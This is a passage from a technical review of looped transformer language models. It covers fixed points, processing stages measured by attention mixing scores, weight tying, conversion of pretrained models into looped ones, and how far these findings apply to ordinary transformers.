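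Harder competition problems barely changed these patterns. In arithmetic, longer numbers did make Huginn's top choice change more often, up from 1.3 times per token to 1.7. Olszowiec and colleagues let the models write out their answers, so a harder problem may lead to more text instead of more loops per token. Difficulty had a clearer effect in *SanSi* (2026), which tests a looped model that makes a single decision per question. The model's answer became final after 1.4 loops on average for questions that three other models all solved, and after 3.0 for questions that only one of them solved.

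None of this work has shown a moving frontier in Huginn. Huang and colleagues found almost no relation between a token's position and when it settled on ordinary text, but most text doesn't require a left-to-right calculation. A better test would give Huginn increasingly long chains of rearrangements and measure how many loops each position takes to settle. Zhang and colleagues left this to future work because a language model's tokenization and answer format would complicate the measurement.

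## What looped models show about ordinary transformers

Nearly all large language models are ordinary transformers, which have no loop map and therefore no fixed points. Fixed-point analysis would matter much more if its results also applied to them. One reason to think they might is that several looped models have fixed points, and the layers within each loop seem to divide the work much as an ordinary transformer's layers do. Explaining a looped model through its fixed points should then explain something about ordinary transformers.

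The claim that looped models reach fixed points is mostly right. Huginn, retrofitted Llama and Parcae do so for nearly all inputs, although Ouro drifts. The rest of the argument depends on how closely looped models resemble ordinary transformers and whether that resemblance has anything to do with the fixed points.

### Stages of processing

In ordinary transformers, layers at different depths do different kinds of work, which researchers call stages of inference. Blayney and colleagues look for three of these stages in looped models. In some layers, often early ones, attention spreads information widely between tokens. Middle layers produce the vectors most useful for tasks such as classification. Late layers refine the prediction of the next token.

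To measure how widely attention spreads, they compute a mixing score. Let $A_{ij}$ be the share of token $i$'s attention that goes to token $j$. For a text of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\frac{H(A_{i,:})}{\log i}, \qquad H(A_{i,:}) = -\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\log A_{ij}.$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if token $i$ attends to a single token and $\log i$ if it attends equally to all $i$ visible tokens. The fourth token, for example, contributes 0 if it attends to one token, 0.5 if it splits its attention equally between two, and 1 if it splits it equally among all four. The score does not depend on which tokens receive the attention, so a layer where every token attends only to itself and a layer where every token attends only to the first one both score 0.

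For the middle stage, Blayney and colleagues train a linear probe at every layer. The probe averages the vectors of a question and one candidate answer, and learns to score the correct answer highest. For the late stage, they use the logit lens to see which answer the model would rank highest if it decoded the state at each layer. On easy science questions, probe accuracy peaked in the middle layers and logit-lens accuracy rose toward the end of the block, broadly as in ordinary models.

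They then correlated the mixing scores of the prelude, all layers in one loop, and the coda with those of an ordinary model at the same relative depths. The table shows averages over several loops.

| Looped model | Ordinary model for comparison | Correlation | Settles at a fixed point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrofitted Llama | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.89 | yes |
| Parcae 770M | Parcae of the same size, trained with one loop | 0.81 | yes |
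| Ouro 1.4B | Llama 3.2 1B | 0.47 | no |
| Huginn | Llama 3.2 1B | −0.24 | yes, for nearly all tokens |

The highest correlation, for retrofitted Llama, is the least surprising because the model consists of 14 of Llama's 16 layers. It shows that those layers kept their roles when they became part of a looped model. Copied layers seem to keep their roles in Ouro too. Its 48-layer version began as two copies of a smaller version's 24 layers, and each half of the larger block goes through Llama's stages separately.

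Parcae provides better evidence that looped models develop these stages on their own, because none of its layers came from an ordinary model and its comparison model has the same design. The stages in both models differ from those in older language models, a difference that Blayney and colleagues attribute to features of the shared design. In this case, those features affected the stages more than looping did.

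Parcae's random loop counts occasionally include a single loop, which could make it behave more like an ordinary transformer. Blayney and colleagues therefore trained small models with exactly four loops and a loss on the final output only. These models still developed stages like those of an ordinary 12-layer transformer. The match was closest in models with a prelude and a coda but no input injection. Adding injection improved the match in the last loop but worsened it in earlier ones. This complicates the argument from fixed points, because most of these designs rely on injection to settle.

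Ouro resembles Llama moderately, although its developers trained it with loops from the start. The correlation is 0.64 in the first loop and lower on average. One difference is that Ouro has no coda, so each loop ends in a state close to a prediction of the next token. In later loops, the early layers have to make this state less like a prediction, which ordinary transformers never have to do. Logit-lens accuracy falls in these loops before it rises again. *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026) similarly found that intermediate states in looped models are closer to predictions over the vocabulary than those in ordinary models.

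Huginn does not match any ordinary model that Blayney and colleagues know of. They suggest that this is because Huginn normalizes the residual stream after every part of every layer, which prevents massive activations from building up. These activations are a few entries with enormous values that often develop in ordinary models and lead many attention heads to focus on the first token. When they removed the massive activations from retrofitted Llama by zeroing the output of one MLP, its stages no longer resembled Llama's.

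This supports their explanation, but removing an important component could disrupt a model's stages for other reasons. Huginn also has no comparison model like Parcae's. Training a single-loop model with Huginn's normalization would show whether the normalization or the looping causes the mismatch.

The table also shows that fixed points and ordinary stages can occur separately. Ouro moderately resembles Llama but doesn't settle to a fixed point, while Huginn settles but doesn't resemble Llama. So the resemblance probably doesn't come from the fixed points.

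A more basic problem is also that the stages describe what happens during one pass through the block, while a fixed point describes how the state changes from one pass to the next. An ordinary transformer has only one pass. In Huginn, probe accuracy rises over about the first ten loops before leveling off, and a comparison of single passes misses this improvement because it happens between passes.

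### Stability beyond the trained number of loops

Blayney and colleagues also examined these stages in their small Parcae models with an adjustable carry. In these models, extra loops were harmless with a carry of 0.25 but raised perplexity with a carry of 1. They compared the mixing scores in loop 16, the trained maximum, with those in each later loop. The pattern of scores stayed nearly the same with a carry of 0.25 but changed substantially with a carry of 1.

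The released models behave similarly. Retrofitted Llama keeps the same pattern of mixing when it runs for many more loops, but Ouro does not.

Part of this result follows from convergence, since attention must settle if the state does. The failure with a carry of 1 is more informative, because the predictions and the stages deteriorated together. However, the growing state could have damaged both, so the experiment does not show that one caused the other.

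Within the trained number of loops, both stable and unstable models can have stages similar to those of ordinary transformers. Stability therefore helps explain why the stages persist when a model runs for more loops than it was trained on, but not why they exist. An ordinary transformer runs each layer only once, so it has no extra loops in which its stages could persist.

### Tied and untied weights can lead to different algorithms

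A looped model and an ordinary transformer might have closely matching stages and still solve a problem differently. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens on their task of tracking rearrangements of objects. Their looped models learned a serial procedure that solved a roughly constant number of positions per loop. They write that ordinary transformers learn a parallel scan on such tasks. If so, an analyst who studied the looped model to understand the ordinary one would learn the wrong algorithm.

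Executing more layers alone doesn't explain the difference between looped and ordinary models. Some of the serial models ran a two-layer block for about 8 loops on 32 positions, or 16 layers in total, and many ordinary transformers are that deep. Adding learned position information, which could help a model carry out a parallel scan, didn't change the procedure either.

The evidence about ordinary transformers is less direct. Zhang and colleagues take the parallel scan from *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu et al., 2023). In their own comparison, they measured only the untied models' accuracy, not which algorithm the models used. Each network had 12 layers and cycled through between 1 and 12 sets of weights. The table shows accuracy per position on sequences of length 64, twice the longest training length.

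| Task and what stays equal | 1 set (fully tied) | 2 sets | 12 sets (ordinary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four objects, equal vector length | 21% | 27% | 26% |
| Four objects, equal parameter count | 21% | 28% | 15% |
| Five objects, equal vector length | 10% | 23% | 15% |
| Five objects, equal parameter count | 10% | 15% | 5% |

With equal parameter counts, the ordinary networks did worst, and on five objects they failed to learn the task. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reusing weights is an essential bias for learning it. But an untied network with the same number of parameters must use much shorter vectors, which alone might cause the failure. With equal vector lengths, the ordinary networks did slightly better than the fully tied ones, though they had about ten times as many parameters. The results do suggest that sharing weights makes good use of a limited number of parameters. Looped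 networks with two sets of weights did best in every row of the table.

All of these networks are small, with at most 25 million parameters, and none started from a pretrained model, so it is uncertain how often tying changes the algorithm in language models. A useful next experiment would compute mixing scores for a tied and an untied model that solve the same task with different algorithms. If their scores matched closely, similar stages would be poor evidence of similar computation.

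Weight tying also limits how researchers can intervene on a model. In an ordinary transformer, they can change the weights of layer 20 and leave the other layers alone, but a looped model uses the same weights in every loop. When Zhang and colleagues altered the MLP weights that seemed most important during a chosen range of loops, the damage was no greater in those loops than in others. To change only one step, researchers have to change the state at that step rather than the weights.

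### Converting an ordinary model into a looped one

Conversion, which puts an ordinary model's own layers into a loop, is the most direct link between ordinary and looped models. McLeish and colleagues compared a looped model built from Llama layers with one of the same shape that started from random weights. After 1,000 training steps, extra loops already made the converted model more accurate, while the randomly initialized model was still near chance. Both were trained on about 120 billion tokens, and extrapolating their loss curves suggests that the randomly initialized model would need at least 950 billion to catch up.

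The layers therefore contain much that is useful in a loop, but conversion also did some damage. McLeish and colleagues removed 6 of TinyLlama's 22 layers and trained the looped model on a mixture of web text, general instruction data and mathematics. With 32 loops, it scored 32.7% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, compared with 35.2% for the original design after the same training. Adding a first phase of 26 billion tokens of web text raised the looped model to 37.7% and the original to 36.5%, but made almost no difference to the looped model's score on GSM8K. The web text seems to have repaired the damage that removing layers did to general language ability, while doing less for mathematical reasoning.

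The fixed point of retrofitted Llama may come as much from the input-injection matrix and further training added during conversion as from Llama's original layers. The matrix sets the carry, which Blayney and colleagues found has a spectral radius of 0.48 in retrofitted Llama, 0.45 in retrofitted TinyLlama and 0.52 in retrofitted OLMo-2. The original models have no such matrix, and their residual connections pass on the whole old state.

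*Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* comes closer to testing the original layers. It converts a 500-million-parameter Qwen model in two ways. One freezes the base weights and trains 6 million added parameters, and the other trains 180 million parameters, including the whole block. The two versions scored 83.8% and 84.0% on a multi-step task. When trained on the intermediate steps, the model learned to perform one step per loop. It kept at least 70% accuracy up to 18 steps, about 1.5 times the depth it had trained on.

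So an ordinary model's layers can carry out a repeated procedure with few added parameters, which is evidence that ordinary layers are reusable. This model keeps taking steps after reaching the answer, so the answer is not a fixed point, but the evidence for reuse doesn't depend on the loop converging.

*One Model, Two Paths* (Shen, Zhao and Li, 2026) found that training a pretrained model to predict well with looped middle layers can make it worse when it runs those layers only once. Training on both outputs together greatly reduced this drop in performance. A converted looped model is therefore not simply the original model with more passes, even if its single-pass accuracy is similar.

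The benefits of conversion may also be limited to small models. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added loops to trained Qwen models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters. They compared each looped model with the same model trained identically without a loop, and with the best way of using the same computation without a loop. Only the 0.8-billion-parameter looped model beat both. At 4 and 9 billion parameters, the looped model did not beat the identically trained one, which takes less computation to run. McLeish and colleagues' gains came from models of about a billion parameters, so the two sets of results are compatible. These results give little reason to think that large ordinary models contain an iterative procedure that only needs more passes to finish.

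### Repeating layers without training

Researchers can also repeat the middle layers of an ordinary model without changing any weights. This is a cleaner test of what the layers already do, and simple repetition usually makes the model worse. In *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran blocks of layers in Gemma 2 2B three times. They tried every possible block, and each one lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran four middle layers of a small Qwen model four times, and its perplexity on LAMBADA rose from about 13 to 1,054.

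Chen and colleagues explain this by comparing a block to a simulation of continuous motion. A block $g$ adds an update to the state, which one can view as moving the state for one unit of time. Running it $K$ times moves the state for $K$ units, but later layers learned to work with the state after one. Chen and colleagues therefore divide the single unit into $K$ smaller steps:

$$x_{k+1} = \left(1 - \tfrac1K\right)x_k + \tfrac1K\,g(x_k).$$

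FPRM's damped loop has the same form but continues until the state settles, whereas this method stops after $K$ steps. Stopping early can leave the state far from the fixed point. For example, the map $h \mapsto 0.5h + 2$ has a fixed point at 4. Starting from 0, one ordinary pass gives 2 and a second gives 3, while two half-size steps give 1 and then 1.75. The damped method ends farther from the fixed point than a single ordinary pass, so any improvement in this example could not come from getting closer to that point.

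The method produces small gains. For example, it raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy from 57.1% to 59.8% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult set of multiple-choice questions. Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, Chen and colleagues count 27 improvements of more than 0.3 points and 12 changes smaller than that. They describe one fixed recipe, but their appendix lists the best configuration found for each result, and these configurations use different layers and numbers of steps. Choosing among them could account for some of the gains. A test on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model is more convincing because they fixed the layers in advance. Accuracy still rose by 0.2 to 1.1 points on eight benchmarks.

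Lys and colleagues stabilize repetition differently, by averaging each new state with all the earlier ones. This raised Gemma 2 2B from 68.8% to 69.5% on WinoGrande, with a margin of error of 1.3 points, and from 25.0% to 26.0% on GSM8K. Llama 3 8B improved on some tests and got worse on others. Adding random noise of the same size as the loop's update generally did worse than the update, which suggests that the update's direction matters. Lys and colleagues take these results as support for the view that layers refine a prediction step by step, but the support is modest because the gains are so small.

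Both groups got the best results from layers near the middle of the network. In one of Chen and colleagues' models, repeating four layers with small steps raised average accuracy by 0.55 points, repeating six lowered it by 0.82, and repeating the whole network lowered it by 27.7. The model apparently still works well when the update made by a short group of middle layers changes slightly, but not when the whole network's update does.

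Chen and colleagues also conclude that the repeated block is not a contraction. Much of their evidence is that Anderson's method, which speeds up the approach to a fixed point, scored 18 points below their damped method with eight steps. This argument is weak because accuracy doesn't measure whether states get closer together. For example, the map $h \mapsto 0.5h + 2$ is a contraction, and Anderson's method would quickly find its fixed point at 4. If later layers needed a state of 2 to work correctly, reaching 4 could still lower accuracy.

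Their conclusion may be right for another reason. These blocks have no input injection, and Blayney and colleagues found that the state grew without limit in the untrained models they tested that lacked it. They also discuss a study by Fumero and colleagues in which pretrained models did converge when iterated, but that study included the model's final normalization in the loop, which kept the state bounded. Whether an ordinary model has a fixed point can therefore depend on which operations a researcher repeats.

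### What carries over and what needs a repeated map

The stages of processing carry over best from looped models to ordinary transformers. If the middle layers of a looped Parcae model mix information heavily, those of the single-loop version probably do too, although results from Huginn show that this depends on the design. The finding is about what the layers do, so it would hold even if the looped model never settled.

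The proof that a looped model's attention settles applies only partly to ordinary transformers. It shows that a layer produces similar attention patterns for similar inputs. This holds even when the layer runs only once, so it also applies to an ordinary layer that receives similar states from two prompts. But it doesn't imply that neighboring layers of an ordinary transformer have similar attention patterns, because their query and key matrices differ.

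Local refinement may also carry over to ordinary transformers. The experiments without training suggest that a small extra step in the direction of a middle layer's update can be harmless or slightly helpful. This result describes the layer only near the states it normally receives, so it doesn't predict what would happen after a hundred repetitions.

Attractors, basins and long-run stability describe what happens when a map repeats indefinitely, so they do not carry over to ordinary transformers, which end after a fixed number of layers. If a disturbance at layer 10 has shrunk by layer 30, the layers in between correct errors in a useful sense. But the model still has no basins, because a basin is a set of starting states with the same long-run behavior, and the model has no long-run behavior.

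Linearization changes in the same way. Near a fixed point, a loop applies the same Jacobian to a disturbance at every pass. An ordinary transformer applies a different one at every layer, and the eigenvalues of the separate matrices don't determine whether the disturbance dies out. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0 & 2\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

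Both matrices on the left have only zero eigenvalues, so applying either one twice erases every disturbance. Applying one and then the other makes some disturbances four times larger.

Layers in real transformers do differ this much. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed the Jacobians of every layer in three ordinary language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the Jacobians of early layers strongly rotate the state, while those of late layers are much closer to symmetric. The directions in which one layer produces its largest changes align barely better than chance with the directions to which the next layer is most sensitive. No single layer's Jacobian can therefore be used in place of the others, whereas a looped model's Jacobian at a fixed point can be used for later loops.

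Fixed-point analysis could still help find mechanisms that looped models share with ordinary transformers. Retrofitted Llama and the original Llama are a good pair for testing this because they started from the same layers, and their vectors may still use similar directions. A researcher could run retrofitted Llama until its state settles, use the Jacobian to find a direction that carries a particular piece of information between two tokens, and then change the original model's state along that direction. If the answer changed in the same way, that would suggest the two models share the mechanism, even though the original Llama has no fixed point.
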